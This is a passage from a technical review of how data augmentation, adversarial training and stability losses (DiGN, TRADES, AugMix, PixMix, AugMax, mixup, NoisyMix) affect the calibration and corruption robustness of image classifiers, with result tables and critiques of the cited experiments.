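This is the cleanest available comparison of the two ingredients, but the stability version differs from the augmented version in both adding a stability loss and computing its label loss on clean pictures instead of noisy ones. The experiment lacks a fairer baseline that applies the label loss to both, L₀(x) + L₀(x + δ). Nguyen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adding clean pictures to noise augmentation recovered 1.9 of the 3.1 points of clean accuracy that the augmentation had lost. Some of the advantage of stability training in the DiGN experiment therefore probably comes from the clean pictures in the label loss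 rather than from the stability loss.

Model selection is another weakness. For every method, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the clean test set, and they chose DiGN's settings for high accuracy on the noisy test pictures. They did not select on ECE, but they still measured it on data they had already used for selection.

The gain on clean pictures also did not appear with two other networks. On CIFAR-100, DiGN lowered the RMS calibration error of ResNet-18 on clean pictures from 8.5% to 6.5%. The error rose from 5.2% to 6.1% with a wider version of ResNet-18, and from 12.6% to 13.8% with DenseNet-121, a network with many more connections between layers, though the rise with DenseNet-121 is within the variation between runs. On noisy pictures, DiGN reduced the error by a large margin with all three networks.

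Training with noise improves calibration less on other kinds of corruption. On the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10, DiGN lowered the RMS calibration error of DenseNet-121 from 32.6% to 6.5%. Across all the common corruptions, which also include blur, weather and compression, it lowered the error from 20.7% to 10.6%. On CIFAR-100, the error across all corruptions fell from 28.6% to 19.2%, so the network was still badly calibrated. Combining DiGN with AugMix covers more kinds of corruption.

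### Searching for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training replaces random copies with worst-case ones. It applies the ordinary label loss to the most damaging perturbation it can find within a radius ε:

adversarial training: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L₀(x + δ)

TRADES, a method from 2019, keeps the label loss on the clean picture and applies a stability loss to the worst perturbation:

TRADES: L₀(x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ))

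TRADES is therefore stability training with a search in place of random noise, just as adversarial training is data augmentation with a search.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The program starts from a random point near the picture and calculates how each pixel affects the quantity to be increased. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases that quantity, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats. TRADES needs the random start because the KL divergence is at its minimum at the clean picture, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction.

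Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis used seven steps to find each worst-case perturbation and let each pixel value change by up to 8/255. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the largest permitted change has a length of 1.7, compared with about 5.5 for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The worst-case perturbations are smaller but do more damage because each is chosen to point in a harmful direction.

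The same experiments give ECE and accuracy for both methods, measured on the same pictures as DiGN:

| | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 2.9% (85.8%) | 16.7% (83.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 1.7% (79.3%) | 14.8% (77.8%) |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 4.4% (59.5%) | 3.2% (61.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 6.2% (50.0%) | 2.2% (50.8%) |

On clean CIFAR-10, TRADES has a large expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.7% but an overconfidence error of zero. The network is therefore underconfident at every confidence level, and its average confidence must be about 67%, which is its accuracy of 83.8% minus the ECE. On noisy CIFAR-100, TRADES has the lowest ECE of all the methods tested, at 2.2%. Adversarial training has the lowest ECE on noisy CIFAR-10, at 1.7%, although its results on CIFAR-100 varied by about two points between runs.

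These low errors come with much lower accuracy. On noisy CIFAR-100 pictures, TRADES is right 51% of the time and DiGN 68%. For most purposes it would be better to take the more accurate network and try to correct its confidence afterwards, since correcting confidence can't restore lost accuracy. Worst-case training makes more sense where somebody may tamper with the inputs.

### Why worst-case training lowers confidence

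A stability loss penalizes confidence, and the penalty is larger for a worst-case perturbation than for random noise. In the earlier example of a network that is right on 80% of its training pictures, noise halved the score difference, and a stability weight of 1 lowered confidence to 75.5%. If a worst-case perturbation removes the difference completely, the same weight lowers confidence to 65.5%.

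In adversarial training, the label loss has a similar effect. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive it for two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class for some picture, a the probability the network gives it, and β the amount by which an attacker can move the output in either direction. The attacker lowers a when the first class is correct and raises it when the second is, so the average loss is

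−z ln(a − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − a − β)

and it is smallest at

a = z − β(2z − 1)

For example, suppose 90% of pictures like this one show a fox and the attacker can move the network's output by 10 percentage points. The network's best output is then 82% rather than 90%. With no attacker, β is zero and the best output is the true probability.

The derivation assumes that β is the same in both directions. This can't hold for pictures with an obvious label, because a probability of 95% can't rise by ten points. Most CIFAR-10 pictures have an obvious label, so there is probably also another cause. Adversarial training fits the network's confidence to its accuracy on attacked pictures. Clean pictures are much easier, so the network gets more of them right than its confidence would predict.

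Ledda and colleagues tested the prediction on 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that resist worst-case perturbations. On clean pictures, 21 of the 23 were underconfident. The median gap was 19 percentage points for the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and about 14 for the eight ImageNet networks. The most underconfident network was right on 86% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, with an average confidence of about 47%. Its accuracy on attacked pictures was 52%, which fits the explanation above.

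They also searched for perturbations that raise confidence as much as possible, rather than ones that change the predicted class. Ten of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks did not become overconfident even under these perturbations. Four of the eight ImageNet networks became overconfident, by 12 to 28 points. The networks' initial underconfidence provides a safety margin against such perturbations, but it also makes their probabilities wrong on ordinary images.

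Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same design. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident on clean pictures, on CIFAR-10-C at severity 4 and under attack, but they were not always better calibrated, especially on clean pictures.

That study's result is weaker than its title suggests, for two reasons. First, it measures overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, so a network that lowers its confidence on everything scores better even if it becomes badly underconfident on the pictures it gets right. Second, many of the robust networks had extra training data that their normal counterparts lacked, so training on worst-case perturbations may not explain the whole difference.

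Confidence also has to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust and normal networks did this about equally well on clean pictures, but that robust networks did worse on corruptions that change a picture's colours, such as fog and contrast. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many forms of adversarial training under the same conditions and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made this separation worse. Poor separation is harder to repair than underconfidence alone. Temperature scaling can raise all the confidences together, but it leaves their order largely unchanged, so confident mistakes still rank near the top.

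The search can also fail unnoticed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes produces networks that resist projected gradient descent but not AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Small batches, a low stability weight, a high learning rate and a large number of classes all made this more likely. In such a network, a low stability loss on the perturbations found in training doesn't mean the probabilities are stable.

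Some recent methods try to keep the resistance to attack without distorting the network's confidence. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, search for perturbed pictures that expose underconfidence and add them to training alongside the usual worst-case ones. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) adapts CLIP, a network that classifies pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 2/255, its method had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the existing methods it was compared with. This result covers only attacked pictures, so it doesn't show how well the network is calibrated on ordinary ones.

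### Perturbing text

Text has no direct equivalent of faint noise, because a word can't change by 1%. A training program can instead replace some words with synonyms, paraphrase the sentence, or add noise to the vectors of numbers that represent the words inside the network. The stability loss can stay the same, because it only compares two lists of class probabilities.

Replacing words from a list of synonyms takes almost no computation. Paraphrasing usually requires a language model, but a program can generate the paraphrases once and reuse them in every epoch. Searching for the worst case is harder for text than for images because the program can't follow a gradient smoothly from one word to another. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are 100 ways to change a single word and nearly four quadrillion ways to change any number of them.

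The main risk is that the original label is wrong for the copy. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" can turn a complaint about a camera into praise. Suppose a tenth of the clearly positive copies come from negative reviews. Augmentation then trains the network to give such text a 10% chance of being negative. A stability loss has the same effect if the network classifies the originals correctly and confidently. This pushes the network towards underconfidence on genuine positive reviews. Checking a sample of the copies for changed labels before training is therefore worthwhile.

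Results from images may not transfer to text. Ferianc and colleagues included two text datasets, newsgroup posts and film reviews. The best methods overall were dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), label smoothing, and a method that alters inputs according to the network's own predictions. Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels, reduced ECE particularly well. None of these methods combines word substitution or paraphrasing with a stability loss, so the study doesn't show how much such a loss would add.

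*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests how changes to the text after training affect the confidence that language models state in words, which is not the same as a class probability. Calibration error was high on the original questions, and for GPT-4 it rose in most cases after adversarial changes to the text. One way of asking for confidence gave much better calibrated answers than the others, but those answers changed more under attack.

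## AugMix: mixed augmentations with a stability loss

Training on copies with Gaussian noise does little to help a model handle rotated or shifted images. AugMix covers a wider range of changes by creating several altered versions of an image using nine simple operations and blending them into one. It also adds a stability loss. Later methods for handling common corruptions often build on AugMix or use it as a baseline.

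### From one picture to three

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis list the nine operations. Five move the picture: rotation, plus slanting and shifting along either axis. The other four change its brightness values: posterizing (using fewer brightness levels), solarizing (inverting bright pixels), equalizing (spreading the levels evenly) and autocontrast (stretching them from black to white). For each training picture, the program does the following:

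1. It starts three chains from the original. In each chain it applies one to three randomly chosen operations, one after another, at random strengths.
2. It averages the three results pixel by pixel, with weights from a Dirichlet distribution. At the default setting, every set of three positive weights that add up to 1 is equally likely.
3. It draws a number m from a Beta distribution, which at the default setting is uniform between 0 and 1. The finished copy is m times the original plus (1 − m) times the average.
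4. It repeats these steps to make a second copy, x″, with fresh random choices.

Suppose one pixel of a fox picture has a brightness of 0.80. The first chain rotates the picture and moves a pixel with a brightness of 0.70 into that position, the second posterizes the original pixel to 0.75, and the third solarizes it to 0.20. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.615. If m is 0.4, the final brightness is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.615, or about 0.69.

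Hendrycks and colleagues blend images from short chains of augmentations because a long chain can make an image unrealistic. The blended image keeps the variety but stays closer to the original.

The network then classifies the original and both copies, and the loss is

L₀(x) + λ · JS(p(x), p(x′), p(x″))

Only the original picture enters the label loss L₀. The stability weight λ is 12 in the original implementation. Suppose the network gives "fox" 90% on the original and 60% and 80% on the copies, as in the earlier three-way example. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.044, or 0.53 after weighting. The label loss is 0.11, so the stability loss makes up five sixths of the total. AugMix's pseudocode has no step that stops the gradient through the clean output, so the stability loss also affects the clean prediction. It pushes the clean "fox" score down by 0.36, while the label loss pushes it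 up by 0.10, so AugMix lowers the clean confidence on a picture like this one.

A weight of 12 is high even after allowing for the small scale of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For small, independent changes, it corresponds to a weight of about 5 on the KL divergence from clean to perturbed predictions, where DiGN uses 0.2 or 0.3.

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination that gives the best accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (blanking out a square) because they may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also left out all noise and blur, so that the test corruptions would be new to the network. Some overlap remains because AugMix keeps equalizing and autocontrast, which also change a picture's contrast.

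### Calibration with AugMix and with Mixup

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four network architectures on CIFAR-10 with each of several augmentation methods, including CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, and Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels. The table gives averages over the four architectures.

| | Clean error | Clean RMS calibration error | Corrupted error | Corrupted RMS calibration error |
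|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.4% | 5.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 4.7% | 30.2% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 4.2% | 30.3% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 5.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 13.9% | 23.5% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 8.5% |

AugMix has the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. On corrupted images, it reduced the error of all four network designs by between 8 and 19 percentage points. The gains on clean images are smaller and less certain. ResNeXt's clean error was 3.0% with and without AugMix. Another design reached 2.2%, but a perfectly calibrated network with the same accuracy could show about that much error from sampling noise alone, with bins of 100 predictions.

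Mixup has the worst calibration on clean pictures and the second best on corrupted ones. Its clean accuracy is 94.8%, so its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and most of its 13.9% calibration error on clean pictures is almost certainly underconfidence. Mixup trains the network on blended labels, which rarely give one class all the probability. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) explains why this underconfidence does little harm on corrupted pictures: networks tend towards overconfidence as corruption grows, and low starting confidence offsets this. Mixup and AugMix thus reach fairly similar calibration on corrupted pictures, Mixup by starting from low confidence and AugMix by more than halving the number of mistakes.

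Hendrycks and colleagues plotted the calibration of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, against corruption severity on ImageNet. They describe the RMS calibration error with ensembles (several networks whose predictions are averaged) and AugMix as remarkably steady, even though classification error rises with severity. The Brier score also improved, partly because AugMix is more accurate. The mean corruption error, which expresses a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, fell from 80.6% to 68.4%.

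### Switching the stability loss off

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on a Wide ResNet, one of the four designs.

| Error on corrupted pictures | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with stability loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with stability loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

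AugMix reduces classification error on CIFAR-10-C by 15.7 percentage points, of which 13.8 come from mixed augmentation alone and 1.9 from the stability loss. On CIFAR-100-C, the loss accounts for 3.9 of the 17.4 points. These error reductions don't show how much of the calibration gain comes from the loss.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured calibration with and without the stability loss in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also combined AugMix with their own method, RLAT, which adds small worst-case changes to both the image and the network's internal features.

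| Accuracy and ECE on corrupted pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6%, ECE 16.6% | 47.5%, ECE 10.0% |
| AugMix pictures, no stability loss | 86.6%, ECE 6.9% | 52.3%, ECE 7.5% |
| AugMix with stability loss | 88.6%, ECE 6.5% | 59.3%, ECE 1.9% |
| AugMix pictures and RLAT, no stability loss | 88.5%, ECE 4.5% | 54.8%, ECE 4.7% |
| AugMix and RLAT, with stability loss | 89.6%, ECE 5.4% | 61.1%, ECE 1.8% |

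On CIFAR-10, almost all of the improvement in calibration comes from the augmented images. The stability loss lowers ECE by 0.4 points in one comparison and raises it by 0.9 in the other. The stability loss matters much more on the ImageNet subset, where augmentation removes 2.5 points of calibration error and the loss removes another 5.6.

The loss seems to have produced most of that second gain by raising accuracy rather than by lowering confidence. If the network without the loss was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on corrupted ImageNet pictures was about 60%. With the loss, it was between 57% and 61%, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than ECE. Confidence therefore hardly changed, while accuracy rose by 7 points to nearly match it.

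It is unclear why the two datasets differ, but networks may fit CIFAR-10 so closely that soft targets lose most of their advantage there.

Kireev and colleagues chose their main settings using the test corruptions, although they report that separate validation corruptions led to the same results. Like the Gaussian-noise experiments, the comparison lacks a baseline that applies the label loss to both clean and altered pictures.

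### PixMix: better calibration from the pictures alone

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) obtained large calibration gains without a stability loss. The method blends a training picture with fractals and with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units of a network. It adds or multiplies pixel values up to four times per picture, then trains on the result with the ordinary label loss.

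The PixMix study also trained networks on images augmented with AugMix, but without the stability loss, because the loss needs at least three times the memory per batch. Its results are therefore a second measurement of AugMix's augmentation alone.

| RMS calibration error | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
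| Ordinary training | 6.4% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| Mixup | 12.5% | 12.1% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| AugMix pictures, no stability loss | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| PixMix | 2.6% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the AugMix pictures alone cut the error from 22.7% to 9.4%. This is consistent with the view of Kireev and colleagues that augmentation accounts for most of the improvement on that dataset. PixMix reduces the error much further without a stability loss, so such a loss isn't necessary for good calibration on corrupted pictures. We can't tell from this table whether PixMix also beats the complete AugMix.

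The choice of pictures to blend in strongly affects calibration. When PixMix blended each picture only with altered versions of itself, the calibration error on CIFAR-100-C was 15.5%, nearly twice the error with fractals and feature visualizations.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the PixMix and AugMix networks on a second set of corruptions, which other researchers had built from different distortions. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, error was 26.4% on both sets. With AugMix, error rose from 12.4% on the usual set to 16.4% on the new one, and RMS calibration error rose from 9.4% to 12.6%. PixMix's calibration error also rose, from 3.7% to 5.3%. Both methods still did much better than ordinary training, but the usual benchmark somewhat overstates how well they handle other corruptions.

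Mixup's calibration was also much worse outside the usual corruptions. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, its calibration error was 44.6%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary training.

The stability of the predicted class depends more on the loss. On ImageNet-P, the complete AugMix method lowered the mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4% in the original experiments. In the PixMix study, AugMix's augmentations without the loss lowered it only from 58.0% to 52.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points.

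### AugMax: searching for the worst blend

AugMix draws its blending weights at random. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for the weights that raise the label loss most. It still picks the operations at random, then adjusts the three chain weights and m in up to ten gradient steps. The copies remain varied but become harder to classify.

The full objective averages the label loss over the clean image and the worst blend, then adds a three-way Jensen-Shannon stability loss over the clean image and two altered copies. The weight on the stability loss is 12 on ImageNet and usually 10 elsewhere. On CIFAR-10-C, raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7%, and a weight of 15 gave 90.3%.

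AugMax also changes the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal values. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet scored 89.0% with AugMix and 90.7% with the complete AugMax. AugMix with the new layers reached 89.7%, so the layers account for part of the gain. On ImageNet-C, the complete AugMax added only 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis later measured calibration for both methods on ResNet-18. The noisy images come from their own experiments.

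| ECE, with accuracy in brackets | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 1.0% (94.9%) | 8.7% (94.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 4.8% (85.0%) | 3.2% (82.3%) |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 2.1% (76.4%) | 15.3% (75.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 15.7% (57.0%) | 8.3% (56.2%) |

AugMax had an overconfidence error of zero in all four tests, so all of its calibration error was underconfidence. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it was right 75.5% of the time with an average confidence of about 60%. Worst-case searches have the same side effect in TRADES. AugMix was well calibrated on clean images but clearly overconfident on noisy CIFAR-100 images, which is consistent with its training without noise.

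Poor tuning may partly explain how underconfident AugMax was. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis used a stability weight of 12 throughout, although Wang and colleagues had found that a weight of 1 worked better for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

### Vision transformers

All the networks so far are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more data or stronger augmentation.

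Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size on ImageNet. They tested many augmentations with and without AugMix's stability loss, which they gave a weight of 12. For the transformer, the loss raised clean accuracy with every augmentation, even simple cropping, and in many cases raised ImageNet-C accuracy by close to 5 points. For ResNet-50, it improved results with some augmentations and worsened them with others.

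The runs with the stability loss also used smaller batches and computed the label loss on clean pictures instead of altered ones, so the stability loss may not account for all of the improvement. Umakantha and colleagues measured accuracy, shape recognition and transfer to new tasks, but not calibration. They also applied label smoothing in every run, which itself lowers confidence. Better accuracy on corrupted pictures would reduce overconfidence if confidence stayed the same. It roughly did for the convolutional networks of Kireev and colleagues, but this would need to be checked for a transformer.

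### The cost of three predictions

AugMix needs three forward passes per training image, one for the original and one for each of its two copies. The intermediate values from all three must be stored for the backward pass, so memory use roughly triples. Umakantha and colleagues had to cut their batches from 512 images to 200 for ResNet-50 and from 400 to 150 for the transformer, and they used four GPUs instead of two. Making each copy also takes about six operations on average and nine at most, while PixMix needs about two.

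Training time can rise by less than these numbers suggest. Wang and colleagues timed ResNet-18 on ImageNet, on a single graphics processor:

- Ordinary training took 2,669 seconds per epoch.
- AugMix took 3,622 seconds, or 36% more.
- AugMax took 5,264 seconds, about twice as long as ordinary training.
- Adversarial training took 37,162 seconds, about 14 times as long.

A likely reason for AugMix's small increase is that such a small network sits idle for much of each epoch while pictures load. AugMix would probably slow the training of a larger network more. None of these methods adds computation after training, because the network classifies each new picture in one pass.

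*Puzzle Mix* (2020) replaces the stability loss to save computation. It blends two AugMix images with a mixup method that tries to preserve the important regions of each, which takes one extra network evaluation instead of two. On CIFAR-100, its error was lower than AugMix's by 3.95 points on clean images and 2.31 points on corrupted ones. Someone interested only in accuracy may therefore do better to use the extra computation for something other than the stability loss.

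### Later methods and the current standing

Some later augmentation methods keep the loss and others drop it. *PRIME* (2021), which draws its distortions from a few general families of random transformations, uses AugMix's Jensen-Shannon loss. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that, on 100 ImageNet classes, PRIME without the loss beats earlier methods on almost every type of corruption except blur, and PRIME with the loss does best on every type.

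The published algorithm of *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) contains no stability loss. IPMix blends fractals into whole pictures or patches, combines this with AugMix-style chains, and keeps the original label. On ImageNet-C, it had a mean corruption error of 63.0% and an RMS calibration error of 7.1%, compared with 65.4% and 7.2% for PixMix, 67.4% and 8.8% for AugMax, and 68.5% and 8.1% for AugMix. IPMix and PixMix are therefore nearly tied on calibration there. IPMix's largest calibration advantage is on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks usually misclassify, where its calibration error is 30% against 44% for PixMix. On ImageNet-R, the figures are 7.0% and 12.3%.

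Recent papers test different things, so it is hard to name a leading method for 2025 and 2026. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) starts from Mixup and two related methods, including NoisyMix, and adds training against worst-case shifts in the data. This lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR images in all six comparisons and left accuracy almost unchanged.

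*InstructMixup* (2026) edits important patches of a picture according to written instructions and keeps the original label. It reports an ECE of 2.8% on clean CIFAR-100 pictures, the lowest among the mixup methods it compares, and attributes this to the unblended labels. That explanation is plausible because blended labels tend to cause underconfidence on clean pictures. But full labels can cause overconfidence on corrupted pictures, so the result may not carry over to them. *InstructMixup* also reports classification error on ImageNet with Gaussian noise and random replacement, a much narrower test of corruption than ImageNet-C. It still includes AugMix as a baseline for fine-tuning large pretrained networks.

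## Adding mixup and noise: NoisyMix and other stacked methods

AugMix blends a picture only with altered versions of itself, so the result keeps its label. Mixup blends two different pictures and their labels. NoisyMix, by Erichson and colleagues, combines both kinds of blending with added noise and a stability loss. Stacking methods usually raises accuracy on corrupted pictures, but several of them also lower the network's confidence, and together they can make it underconfident.

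### Mixup

In each training step, the program pairs every picture xᵢ with a randomly chosen picture xⱼ and draws a number λ between 0 and 1. It then trains the network on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with the label ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If xᵢ shows a fox, xⱼ shows a dog and λ is 0.7, the target is 70% fox and 30% dog. The label loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities. The blend is not strictly a perturbation, because its correct label differs from the original one. Plain mixup also has no stability loss.

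The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls the strength of the mixing. At α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely, and the picture with the larger share makes up 75% of the blend on average. At α = 0.2, most blends are close to one of the two pictures, and the larger share averages 90%.

*On Mixup Training* reports better calibration with mixup than with ordinary training on several small image datasets and on ImageNet. ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger mixing raised ECE because it made the networks underconfident. Overconfidence error continued to fall, so choosing α by that metric alone would have led to too much mixing.

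This may explain why published results on mixup disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues found that mixup more than doubled the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* used α = 1, which gave the best results in its search, and its mixup networks were underconfident on clean CIFAR-100 images.

The calibration benefit depends on labels that match the proportions of the blend on average, whether or not each label is soft. *On Mixup Training* reports an experiment that blended the pictures as usual but gave each blend the full label of the picture with the larger share, and the benefit disappeared. Under this rule, every blend of 70% fox and 30% dog has the label "fox", so the label loss pushes the network towards 100% fox. If the program instead labelled 70% of such blends "fox" and the other 30% "dog", the average loss would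 be the same as with blended labels.

Mixup also works on text if it blends the word embeddings. It improved the calibration of a small sentence classifier on all three text datasets in the same study.

### Hidden features and noise

Manifold Mixup blends the internal features of two pictures at a hidden layer of the network, and blends the labels as before. Noisy feature mixup, which NoisyMix builds on, also adds two kinds of random noise to the blend, at the input or at a hidden layer:

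M(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1 + σ₁ξ₁) ⊙ (λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ) + σ₂ξ₂

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random noise, σ₁ and σ₂ set their strength, and ⊙ multiplies each value in the blend by its own factor. If a blended pixel has a brightness of 0.6, the multiplicative noise is +0.1 and the additive noise is −0.02, the result is 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.02 = 0.64.

### The NoisyMix loss

For a pair of pictures, the NoisyMix loss is

L₀(M(xᵢ, xⱼ)) + γ · JS(p(M(xᵢ, xⱼ)), p(M(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)))

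where L₀ is the label loss with the blended label, γ is the stability weight, and x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are AugMix copies of the two pictures. One training step works as follows:

1. The program makes an AugMix copy of the fox picture and one of the dog picture.
2. It blends the two clean pictures, say 70 to 30, and adds noise.
3. It blends the two copies in the same proportions with the same noise.
4. It computes the label loss on the clean blend and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions for the two blends.

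Suppose the network predicts 60% fox, 35% dog and 5% cat for the clean blend, and 50%, 35% and 15% for the blend of copies. The label loss is 0.67, and its minimum is 0.61, reached when the prediction matches the blended label. The stability loss is 0.015 before weighting and can fall to zero. In their experiments, Erichson and colleagues used the three-way version of the divergence, as in AugMix.

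Both blends share the same λ and the same noise, so the stability loss mainly penalises differences caused by the AugMix operations. Unlike DiGN's, it doesn't directly compare a noisy image with a noise-free one. The noise acts mostly through the label loss, so it works more like ordinary augmentation.

The paper is unclear about whether the label loss includes the AugMix copies, which matters for an implementation. Its main text lists the copies, with their original labels, as part of the training set, but its theory section computes the label loss on clean images only.

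### What the theorem covers

Erichson and colleagues prove a lower limit on the NoisyMix loss. They first rewrite the label loss so that each picture keeps its own label and the other picture in the blend acts as a disturbance:

disturbance = (1 − λ)(xⱼ − xᵢ) + noise

The rewritten loss draws λ from a different distribution, which gives the labelled picture the larger share on average. They then multiply the disturbance by a small number ε and work out how the loss behaves as ε shrinks. In simplified form, the result is

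NoisyMix loss ≥ average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ rᵢ of L₀(xᵢ + δ) + γ · S + ε² · R + smaller terms

The first term is the label loss under the worst perturbation within a radius rᵢ of each training image. This radius depends on the image and grows with the amount of mixing. S is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between clean and augmented predictions, scaled down slightly. R combines penalties on how steeply and how unevenly the output changes. A low NoisyMix loss therefore limits the sum of these terms, which is a reason to expect some resistance to small perturbations.

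The proof needs strong assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the network already classifies every training picture correctly.
- Near each training picture, the raw score is a linear function of the pixel values with no constant term. ReLU networks with max pooling meet this condition only if their layers add no constants (biases), and most networks do add them.
- The pictures average to zero, both before and after augmentation.
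- The program mixes the inputs only, not the hidden features.

The mixing must also be weak, but with ordinary mixup at α = 1, the other image makes up a third of the blend on average in the rewritten loss.

The theorem does not cover calibration. It does not relate a network's confidence to its accuracy on new images, so an overconfident network can satisfy it. Confidence comes up in the theory only in a remark that smoothing the output's curvature can reduce confidence. The remark does not give the size of the reduction, which improves calibration only if the network starts out overconfident.

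A small demonstration supports the claim about smoothness. On 500 points in two dimensions, NoisyMix gave a smoother boundary between the classes than the other methods. Test accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.8%, but with one random seed and 250 test points, that is only five more points classified correctly.

### Accuracy with the parts switched on and off

The proceedings version of the paper tests the ingredients of NoisyMix in ten combinations, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The most useful ones are these:

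| Accuracy | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Feature mixing | 81.8% | 53.2% |
| Feature mixing and noise | 80.2% | 58.7% |
| AugMix pictures | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| AugMix pictures, stability loss | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| AugMix pictures, stability loss, noise | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| AugMix pictures, feature mixing, noise | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| AugMix pictures, feature mixing, stability loss | 82.1% | 69.3% |
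| All four (NoisyMix) | 81.3% | 71.9% |

The AugMix pictures alone account for 16.6 of the 24.5 points that NoisyMix gains on corrupted pictures. The stability loss adds 3.3 points when combined with the other three ingredients and 2.9 points when combined with the AugMix pictures alone, so its benefit barely depends on the mixing and noise.

The effect of noise depends much more on the methods it is combined with. Adding it to feature mixing gains 5.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Adding it to AugMix images with a stability loss makes almost no difference.

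On ImageNet-C, NoisyMix reached 52.3% accuracy with ResNet-50, compared with 48.3% for AugMix and 39.2% for ordinary training. Excluding the noise corruptions, which resemble the noise used to train NoisyMix, cuts its lead over AugMix by about half, to 52.4% against 50.5%. NoisyMix also had the lowest mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, 28.5% against 37.6% for AugMix.

No version of this experiment measured calibration. The stability loss and the mixing both change confidence, so the accuracy figures can't show whether the probabilities improved.

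### Calibration on artistic renditions

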